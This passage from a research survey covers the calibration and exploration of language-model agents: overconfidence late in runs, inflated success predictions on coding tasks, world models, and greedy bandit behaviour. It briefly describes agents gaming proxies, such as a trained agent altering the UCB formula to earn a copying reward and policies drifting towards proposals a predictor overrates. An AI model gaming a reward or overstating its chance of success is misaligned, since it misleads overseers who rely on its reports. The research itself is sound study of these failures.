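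Responses can also reduce uncertainty, for example when a customer answers a question or the agent reads a script before running it. A measure that only averages the uncertainty of the agent's actions does not account for this. In one set of tasks, that average fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

### Why calibrated steps don't add up to a calibrated run

Even perfect confidence in each step doesn't determine the chance that a whole run succeeds. Suppose an agent needs two steps to succeed, gives each a 90 percent chance and is calibrated on both. The chance that both succeed is

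0.9 × 0.9 + 0.09ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If they are independent, the chance is 81 percent. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 90 percent. If they never fail in the same run, it is 80 percent, because one run in ten fails at the first step and another one in ten at the second.

If an agent has calibrated confidence of 90 percent in each of ten steps, the whole task could succeed in anywhere from 0 to 90 percent of runs. If the only failures come from a missing password that ruins every step in a tenth of runs, 90 percent of runs succeed. If every run instead fails at exactly one step, with each step equally likely, no run succeeds. Multiplying the ten confidence levels gives about 35 percent, which is wrong in both cases.

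The chance that an agent makes no mistakes over a series of steps is the product of each step's chance of success given that all the earlier ones succeeded. Lin and colleagues compared this with the product of the steps' separate success rates in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to find and move objects. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. For one model, multiplying the separate success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49 percent, but the measured chance of making no mistakes was 62 percent. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14 and 27 percent. The measured chances were higher because mistakes tended to occur in the same runs, which left more runs without any.

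Multiplying the step probabilities therefore underestimates the chance of success if those probabilities are right and mistakes cluster. In practice, overconfidence about each step often matters more. If an agent gives each step a 95 percent chance of success when the true chance is 90 percent, and the steps are independent, it will predict a 60 percent chance of completing ten steps when the true chance is 35 percent. Lin and colleagues saw this effect in chains of four unrelated questions, where expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where mistakes were measurably correlated, overconfidence about single answers contributed about ten times as much to the error as the correlation did.

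All these calculations assume that one failed step ruins the run, but real agents can often retry. A step could instead count as successful if the task can still be completed afterwards. The conditional probabilities then give the right answer even for agents that recover from mistakes, but nobody can observe this kind of success during the run.

### Overconfidence late in a run

It is simpler to ask the agent at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed, and to compare its answers with the final result. Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) for this purpose. It sorts the predictions from all steps of all runs into bins and calculates

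TC-ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) · |success rate in bin *m* − average prediction in bin *m*|

where nₘ of the *n* predictions fall into bin *m*. This is the ordinary ECE, except that each run supplies several predictions with the same outcome.

Pooling predictions from different steps can hide errors. Suppose 100 runs begin and 60 succeed. Fifty runs are still going at step 10, and 15 of those succeed. An agent that always states a 50 percent chance of success is 10 points too low at step 1 and 20 points too high at step 10. But 75 of the 150 predictions from these two steps belong to successful runs, so the pooled TC-ECE is 0.

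Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in real runs. They tested two models on 300 HotpotQA questions, which require looking up several articles, and allowed at most six steps per question. They also tested two models on ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps. Each gap in the table is the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap | TC-ECE |
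|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 | 0.209 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 | 0.650 |

All four agents were more overconfident late in a run than early, though Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 predictions. This is probably mainly because easy tasks finish early. On HotpotQA, 77 percent of Qwen's three-step runs succeeded, but only 13 percent of those that reached the sixth step did. Runs that are still going tend to involve harder tasks, and the agents didn't lower their confidence enough to reflect that. In terms of the selection identity, the number of steps taken carries information about success that the stated confidence leaves out.

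The researchers therefore compared stated confidence with a baseline that uses only the number of steps taken. They fitted this baseline to the outcomes of other runs, which gives it an advantage in calibration, so ranking is a fairer test. On ALFWorld, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.76 with Qwen and 0.77 with Llama, against 0.53 and 0.29 for stated confidence. Llama's confidence ranked runs worse than chance because it tended to be higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, most runs have about three steps, so the step count is of little use for predicting outcomes. Gemini's confidence ranked its runs better than the baseline did, while the older Qwen model's advantage was too small to be reliable.

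Fitting a correction to the stated numbers didn't solve the problem. For Qwen on HotpotQA, it reduced the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. For Llama, the corrected predictions were nearly constant at 11 percent, the share of all predictions that came from successful runs. Their TC-ECE was below 0.001, but they contained no information about which runs would fail.

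Confidence in single steps was no more reliable. On ALFWorld, both models were underconfident about their steps on average, even late in a run, when they were very overconfident about the task. Yet they gave their first mistaken action an average confidence of about 85 percent. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later returned to where it had been before the mistake, but at most one in ten succeeded. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents used up their remaining steps recovering from the mistake.

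*Last Step Matters* (2026) seems to find the opposite trend. Halfway through long tasks, agents stated an average confidence of 77 percent, although only 31 percent of the runs succeeded. Their confidence at the last step was better calibrated, though still much too high. The two studies partly measure different things. Every run has a halfway point and a last step, so *Last Step Matters* compares the same runs at two moments, whereas only long runs have a fortieth step. This doesn't fully explain the opposite trends, because Qwen's predictions on HotpotQA were also too high in the last quarter of its runs and too low in the middle. The pattern within a run probably depends on the task and the model.

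Even a calibrated probability of failure wouldn't be enough to decide when a person should step in. Suppose opening a file and sending an email each have a 10 percent chance of being a mistake. If the loss is 1 unit for a check, 0.5 for opening the wrong file and 100 for emailing the wrong person, the expected losses from the two mistakes are 0.05 and 10, so only the email is worth checking.

### Predicted and actual success on coding tasks

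Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. An agent based on each model attempted every task. A second agent based on the same model, which could read files but not run code, then estimated the chance of success. In one version it saw only the task and the existing code, in another it also saw the finished change, and in a third it was told to look for bugs in the finished change before giving an estimate.

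| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the attempt | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average prediction of success was at least 20 percentage points too high. Estimates made before the attempt ranked the tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, although they used less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking code change distracts the agent judging it from how hard the task is. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45 percent chance of success because solving it would require knowing the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the finished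 code, another agent put the chance at 82 percent, but the code failed.

The evidence for this advantage is weak, however. All three models showed it, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With GPT, for example, the 95 percent interval for the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

Looking for bugs lowered all three models' predictions, but it didn't necessarily make them better at judging the code. GPT's confidence fell almost equally for working changes (11 points) and faulty ones (12 points). A simple correction fitted to the ordinary estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Claude's confidence fell by 8 points for working changes and 16 for faulty ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. This suggests that the search helped these two models tell good code from bad, but again the differences weren't statistically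 significant.

The researchers also asked for estimates during the attempts. Claude's average prediction fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate. But it fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so the drop was a poor predictor of the outcome. This late underconfidence is the reverse of the late overconfidence on ALFWorld. Here too, every run has a three-quarter point, so the later estimates don't come only from long and difficult runs.

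Asking several models doesn't necessarily help. In 87 percent of cases, all three models agreed before the attempt on whether the task would succeed, but they were right in only 13 percent of those cases. As with ensembles of reward models, agreement is poor evidence when the models share the same bias.

Later studies did not repeat this experiment exactly, but they found the same bias in other models. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted their success on terminal tasks from the description alone. All of them were overconfident, by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the models' predictions fell by less than their success rates, so the gaps grew by 2 or 3 points. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for their confidence and found overconfidence with all three.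 It concludes that such scores can help rank cases but need correction before they are used as probabilities.

These studies don't establish how large the bias is in the strongest current models. It may not shrink as models become more capable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more HotpotQA questions correctly than the older Qwen model but was twice as badly calibrated.

### Predicting what an action will do

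An agent needs a world model to predict what its next command will do, rather than only whether the task will succeed. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team also trained a language model as a world model before using it as an agent. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33 to 40 percent.

The agent sometimes predicted the result of a command in its reasoning before running it. In one task, it had to set up a mailing list on a server that kept rejecting the list's address. Before the extra training, the agent wrongly expected that changing the mail routing would be enough, and it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient before the routing, so it added the address to the server's known recipients. Across all such predictions, the share that matched the actual result rose from 69.9 to 78.3 percent.

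The agent may have become better at predicting, but its choice of commands could also have changed. Suppose an agent is right about 90 percent of familiar commands and 50 percent of unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy is 70 percent if it uses each kind half the time, and rises to 78 percent if it switches to 70 percent familiar commands, even though its world model hasn't changed. The published figures can't separate these explanations, because they cover only commands the agent ran, and only turns in which it wrote down a prediction.

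In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a separate world model that predicts the outputs of programs for machine-learning tasks. Running such a program can take hours, so an accurate prediction saves a lot of time. They trained the model on about 497,000 earlier programs and their outputs, including error messages and scores. On 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks, 77.9 percent of its predictions matched the real outputs, compared with 41.1 percent for the best general-purpose model they tried. On three tasks outside its training data, the trained model's accuracy was 53.3 percent.

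An agent then used these predictions to choose among four candidate programs at each step. The world model's confidence is the probability it gives to the most likely kind of result, such as a clean run or a particular error. Its predictions were more often right when this confidence was high, so the agent relied on the prediction when confidence was high and ran the selected program when it was low. This cut the time spent running programs by 30 to 40 percent. The agent's average leaderboard percentile changed by −0.9 to +4.7 points, depending on how it picked its candidates.

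Two further rules determine which errors the agent can discover. The agent always runs a program whose predicted score is the best so far, which guards against the optimizer's curse. But it never runs a program that the world model expects to exceed the time limit, which is the outcome the model predicts worst. If the agent wrongly rejects a good program, it never finds out, like the learner that gave up on the better slot machine.

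### Correcting a predictor where the policy goes

Training a policy against such a predictor makes selection much stronger. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, studied this with LM2LM, a system that learns to propose better ways of training language models. Testing a proposal means training a model, which takes about 45 hours on one advanced chip in their example. Reinforcement learning might need 25,600 such tests, costing more than $16 million. LM2LM instead uses a fixed language model to predict each proposal's benefit from records of earlier experiments, and takes that prediction as the reward.

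As with other world models, training can push the policy towards proposals that the predictor overrates. LM2LM therefore pauses periodically, actually tests a few of the current policy's highest-rated proposals, and adds the results to the predictor's records. With these updates, the predictor largely kept its ability to rank proposals, whereas it eventually did worse than chance when the researchers left its records unchanged.

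On new tasks with ordinary language models, proposals from the trained system, LM2LM, reduced the models' prediction error by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text, but 39 percent of them made the result worse. GPT-6-sol's proposals reduced the error by an average of 0.007, and proposals from the model LM2LM started from increased it by 0.008.

This is the most direct evidence here that a language model's predictions can fail on actions that another model has learned to choose, and that outcome feedback can correct them. LM2LM tests only proposals with high ratings, so the feedback mostly corrects overestimates. A good proposal with a low rating stays untested unless the new records raise its rating.

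### Comparing chosen and unchosen actions

Measuring drift requires comparing how well an agent predicts the action it takes with how well it predicts the other sensible actions in the same situation. None of these studies makes that comparison. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports accuracy for actions the agent took, MLE-World was tested on a fixed collection of programs, and LM2LM tests the predictor as the policy changes.

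To tell whether an agent drifts towards predictable or unpredictable actions, we need to compare its accuracy on the actions it chose with its accuracy on those it rejected. For example, an agent might correctly predict 78 percent of the commands it runs. It drifts towards unpredictable actions if it would have been right about 90 percent of the commands it rejected, and towards predictable ones if it would have been right about only 60 percent.

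Good calibration on a benchmark can't fill this gap, because a benchmark usually contains actions that someone else chose, and an agent's own choices may depend on information that its stated confidence leaves out. Even an agent that is calibrated on both the commands it runs and the commands it rejects may predict outcomes much better for one group than for the other.

The missing experiment is feasible for coding agents because researchers can copy a computer's state. At each step, the agent would list several sensible commands, predict the result of each and choose one. The researchers would run every command in its own copy of the same state and compare the prediction error for the chosen command with the errors for the others. Repeating each command would show how much of the error comes from randomness.

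MLE-World has most of what is needed to test whether the program an agent selects is the one whose output its world model predicts worst. The agent considers four programs at each step, and the world model predicts an output for each. In a separate reference test, Ko and colleagues also ran all four candidates. The new test would combine the predictions with these real runs.

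## Whether language-model agents choose familiar or unfamiliar actions

Researchers have rarely compared how well agents predict the results of actions they choose with how well they predict the results of actions they reject, but they have often measured whether agents repeat old actions or try new ones. These measurements are indirect evidence about drift, because familiar actions usually have more predictable results.

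An action can be familiar because it is common in the model's training data, like a standard deletion command, or because the agent has already tried it in the current task. Bandit experiments mainly test the second kind of familiarity, since the model can't learn from its training data which of ten coloured buttons gives the highest reward.

### Greedy choices in bandit tasks

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models 64 bandit problems with ten buttons and 50 rounds each. When the models wrote out their reasoning before each choice, the smallest, with 2 billion parameters, tried 40 percent of the buttons on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65 percent. Without written reasoning, all three tried only 25 percent. The models mostly stopped trying new buttons after about ten rounds, and their regret stayed well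 above that of the upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB).

Behaviour like this means strongly negative drift. Suppose the buttons' average rewards and the noise each have a variance of 1. If an agent has tried one button 29 times, three others seven times each and six not at all, its expected squared error is 0.03 for the button it has tried most and 0.64 for a button drawn at random. Picking the most-tried button again therefore gives a drift of 0.03 − 0.64 = −0.61.

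Schmied and colleagues call this tendency to stay with the best button so far greediness. They also found a frequency bias, in which a model repeats the most common action in its history even if that action earns a low reward. When the history contained many repeats of one button, the smallest model picked that button 96 percent of the time, while the largest picked it 14 percent of the time and was mostly greedy.

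The models also often failed to act on what they had worked out. When told to write out UCB, calculate its values and act on them, the largest model identified the right button in 87 percent of cases. But after a correct calculation, it chose that button only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures in a small maze, where gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that a wall blocked its path but still tried to walk that way.

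### Training that raises reward but not exploration

Reinforcement learning on bandit problems made the smallest Gemma model try about 12 percentage points more of the buttons. Adding a reward for each untried button during training had a larger effect, raising the share tried to 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for ordinary training. Having the agent try every button once at the start helped most. The largest model then almost matched the UCB algorithm, so it could use information well but didn't collect enough of it on its own.

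An agent can earn more reward without exploring better. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on five-armed bandits lasting 50 rounds and tested them over 300 rounds. One version learned from the bandit's rewards, and another earned a reward whenever it made the same choice as UCB. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column counts the runs, out of 64, in which the agent never picked the best arm after round 150.

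| Agent | Average reward | Best arm chosen | Highest average chosen | Best arm abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0 |
| Trained on rewards | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 3 |
| Trained to copy UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 6 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 3 |
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 16 |

Both trained agents earned more than the untrained model, but they sometimes permanently stopped choosing the best arm, which the untrained model never did. The difference between six runs and three is too small to show that the copying agent is less reliable than UCB.

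UCB itself picks the arm with the highest average in 95 percent of rounds, so an agent can earn most of the copying reward by being greedy. The copying agent's written reasoning almost always contained an altered version of UCB's formula. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, which in this experiment was

0.5 · √(log t / n)

where *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is the number of times the agent has tried that arm. If the agent neglects an arm, *t* keeps growing and so does the arm's bonus. The copying agent replaced log *t* with log(n + 1), so a neglected arm's bonus never changes.

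Suppose one arm has paid 0.2 on average over two tries, and another has paid 0.9 on average over all the remaining rounds. UCB returns to the first arm after about 150 rounds. Under the agent's formula, with the same constant, the first arm's score stays at 0.57, so the agent never tries it again. This is the same kind of lock-in as with the learner that gave up on the better slot machine.

### Early commitment to one option

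Agents that delegate work also commit early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 pass arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, one correct 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, the models tended to settle on one agent within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it. The UCB algorithm usually tested both agents and then favoured the better one.

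Fifty rounds provide little evidence about which agent is better, so a model can explore well and still choose the worse one. Even after 25 tests of each, the better agent would be ahead only about 70 percent of the time. But the models committed to one agent long before they had that much evidence.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on two arms that each gave a reward 25 percent of the time. Each model played 200 runs of 100 rounds. At the least random setting, the models chose the same arm in at least 80 percent of rounds in 90 to 97 percent of runs. They switched arms after only 3 to 9 percent of failures. This didn't lower their expected reward, since the arms were equally good, but they had too little evidence to establish that.

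The researchers then raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. At the highest temperature, DeepSeek still stayed with the same arm after about 85 percent of failures. Gemini became less rigid but less effective. When one arm gave a reward 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent, Gemini chose the better arm 65 percent of the time, down from 98 percent. It switched arms after about a third of its successes, and about 2 percent of its answers were invalid.

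These models are probably less rigid in normal use than they were in the experiment. They had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason first, and the same restriction sharply reduced exploration in the Gemma experiments.

### Why probable actions tend to be familiar

A language model learns to give high probability to text that resembles its training data, so an agent that chooses commands using those probabilities will tend to choose common ones. Suppose it gives the ordinary command a probability of 90 percent and the undocumented script 10 percent. Doubling the temperature makes these 75 and 25 percent. This change depends only on the original probabilities, whereas UCB's bonus is larger for actions the agent has tried less. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue for this reason in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current agents explore stochastically rather than curiously.

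An agent's history can strengthen the preference. Each action becomes part of the text that the model continues, and a model that has learned to continue patterns may repeat it. Schmied and colleagues suggest that pretraining produces the frequency bias in this way. But the frequency bias can't fully explain the preference, because the largest Gemma model mostly avoided that bias and was still greedy.

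Tasks with realistic actions provide more direct evidence of habits from training. In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to turn on a red light bulb in a simulated science laboratory. The bulb was not in the room, but the agent followed its instructions literally and tried to focus on the bulb instead of searching for it. Its score stayed flat even with further training.

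In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions into agents' working environments. On Terminal-Bench, the agents came across the solution in about 80 percent of runs but opened or used it in only 37 to 50 percent. In a separate test on software repairs, agents with a dedicated file editor ignored the solutions they found more often than agents with only a command line. The researchers suspect that the editor triggers a learned routine. Agents may also ignore a solution because using it looks like cheating, so ignoring it doesn't necessarily show a lack of curiosity.

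### Rewards, memory and instructions that encourage exploration

Rewarding only task success doesn't reliably teach agents to explore. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore simulated environments without a task and counted how many important places, objects and possible actions the agents discovered. Agents trained only to complete tasks often stopped exploring early, covered little of the environment or kept returning to a few familiar situations. Alternating task training with training that rewarded discoveries increased exploration and improved performance on later tasks.

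Liu and colleagues' agent writes notes about its attempts and consults them in later ones. It also earns a novelty bonus of 1/*n* for reaching a situation, where *n* is the number of similar situations in its memory. The method raised performance over a standard reinforcement-learning method by 128.6 percent in the simulated laboratory and by 11.3 percent on an online shopping task. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the extra exploration contributed.

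Instructions can help in simple cases. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, told models either to pull the arm with the highest chance of success or to find out which arm that was. The second instruction reduced regret. With it, GPT-4 did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling when the success rates of two arms differed by at least 0.4, but it struggled when the difference was 0.2.

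Instructions were less effective when agents had to choose whom to consult on harder questions. Choi and colleagues found that agents told to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than agents that chose at random. Exploration and task performance both improved when an algorithm with a UCB-style bonus made the choice instead.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Stronger models still commit early in some search tasks. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) hid rewards in a branching tree where some branches look good at first but lead nowhere. With 36 queries, GPT-5 found 58 percent of the highest possible reward, compared with 94 percent for a simple search rule. With 60 queries, the figures were 77 and 97 percent.

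Splitting a fixed number of queries between several separate runs improved the models' results, although the researchers prove that this can't help an optimal searcher. Starting over probably helps because it removes the model's earlier commitment. But the researchers designed these tasks so that committing early would hurt results, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary work.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) describes a laboratory simulation in which each agent had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidate proteins. The agent could use each measurement to test a new candidate or re-test an old one, and agents made errors in both directions. The table shows results for an artificial set of candidates and for real data on a protein called GB1. The best possible value is 8.76 in both. The guessing rule is a short program that tries small changes to its best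 candidate.

| Agent | Re-tests, artificial | Value of final pick | Re-tests, GB1 | Value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Three models used most of their measurements on candidates whose results they could already predict fairly well. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly tried new candidates, and on the artificial data it often chose its winner based on a single lucky reading. The comparison slightly favours the guessing rule, because the researchers picked its number of re-tests after seeing which number worked best.

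The three models that re-tested most seem to have done so because they could not come up with new candidates to try. Giving them a summary of their past measurements changed their re-testing rate by at most five percentage points, but giving them a list of untried candidates reduced it in all three. They also re-tested often when readings were exact, although repeating an exact measurement provides no new information.

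*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. Agents played each game five or ten times and could learn from earlier attempts. In games that stayed the same, consecutive attempts were more similar for the agents than for the three best human players, with average similarities of 0.66 and 0.54. After a worse attempt, agents reached a new personal best on the next one 22 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for these players.

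In one game, an Opus 5 agent concluded after several failures that it couldn't make more valuable gems, and went back to recipes it knew. But repeating what works also has advantages. Opus 5.5 had a higher average score than the best human player in each game (61.0 against 53.5), though a lower peak (80.1 against 84.3). The human peak is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of 21 to 30 people for each game.

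### Seeking or avoiding uncertainty itself

An agent may repeat actions out of habit or for reward, rather than to avoid uncertainty. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested aversion to uncertainty more directly by offering models bets. When the chances were known, Qwen3-4B closely followed expected value, so it showed no aversion to randomness (aleatoric uncertainty). But it avoided epistemic uncertainty, strongly preferring a bet with a known 50 percent chance of winning to one with an unknown chance and the same expected value. These were one-off hypothetical choices, however, so learning the unknown chance had no later use.

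Agents can also seek information first. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents in a noisy grid world generally scanned and measured their surroundings early, then switched to moving and using objects. The environment included scanning and measuring as explicit actions, so the agents didn't have to devise their own ways to gather information. Reading a file before running it is a similar action for a coding agent, and it is both familiar and informative.

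### Familiar actions with unpredictable results

A preference for familiar actions leads to predictable results only if the environment behaves as the agent expects. In one of Li and colleagues' games, stealing a coworker's lunch leads to a promotion and working hard doesn't. An agent that relies on what it knows about offices will choose the very familiar action of working hard and wrongly predict a promotion.

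Actions that worked earlier in the same task can mislead an agent too. In some games, the characters, objects or layout changed between attempts while the underlying rule stayed the same. Some agents kept choosing the same position on a menu after the menu had changed. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose by 4.9 points per attempt when the game stayed the same and by 2.2 when it changed. Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier characters to new ones, and its score rose by 4.1 and 3.5 points respectively.

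The same habit can therefore produce drift in either direction. Suppose an agent has two sensible actions and picks the more familiar one 80 percent of the time. In an ordinary project, it mispredicts the familiar action 5 percent of the time and the less familiar one 30 percent of the time. Its average error is 10 percent, compared with 17.5 percent if it chose at random, so its drift is −0.075.

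In a project with unusual rules, an agent might mispredict the familiar action 40 percent of the time but the unfamiliar one only 10 percent, because the unfamiliar one is clearly documented. If the agent chooses the familiar action 80 percent of the time, its average error is 34 percent, compared with 25 percent for a random choice, so its drift is +0.09. If its confidence in the familiar action comes from ordinary projects, it will also be overconfident in this one.
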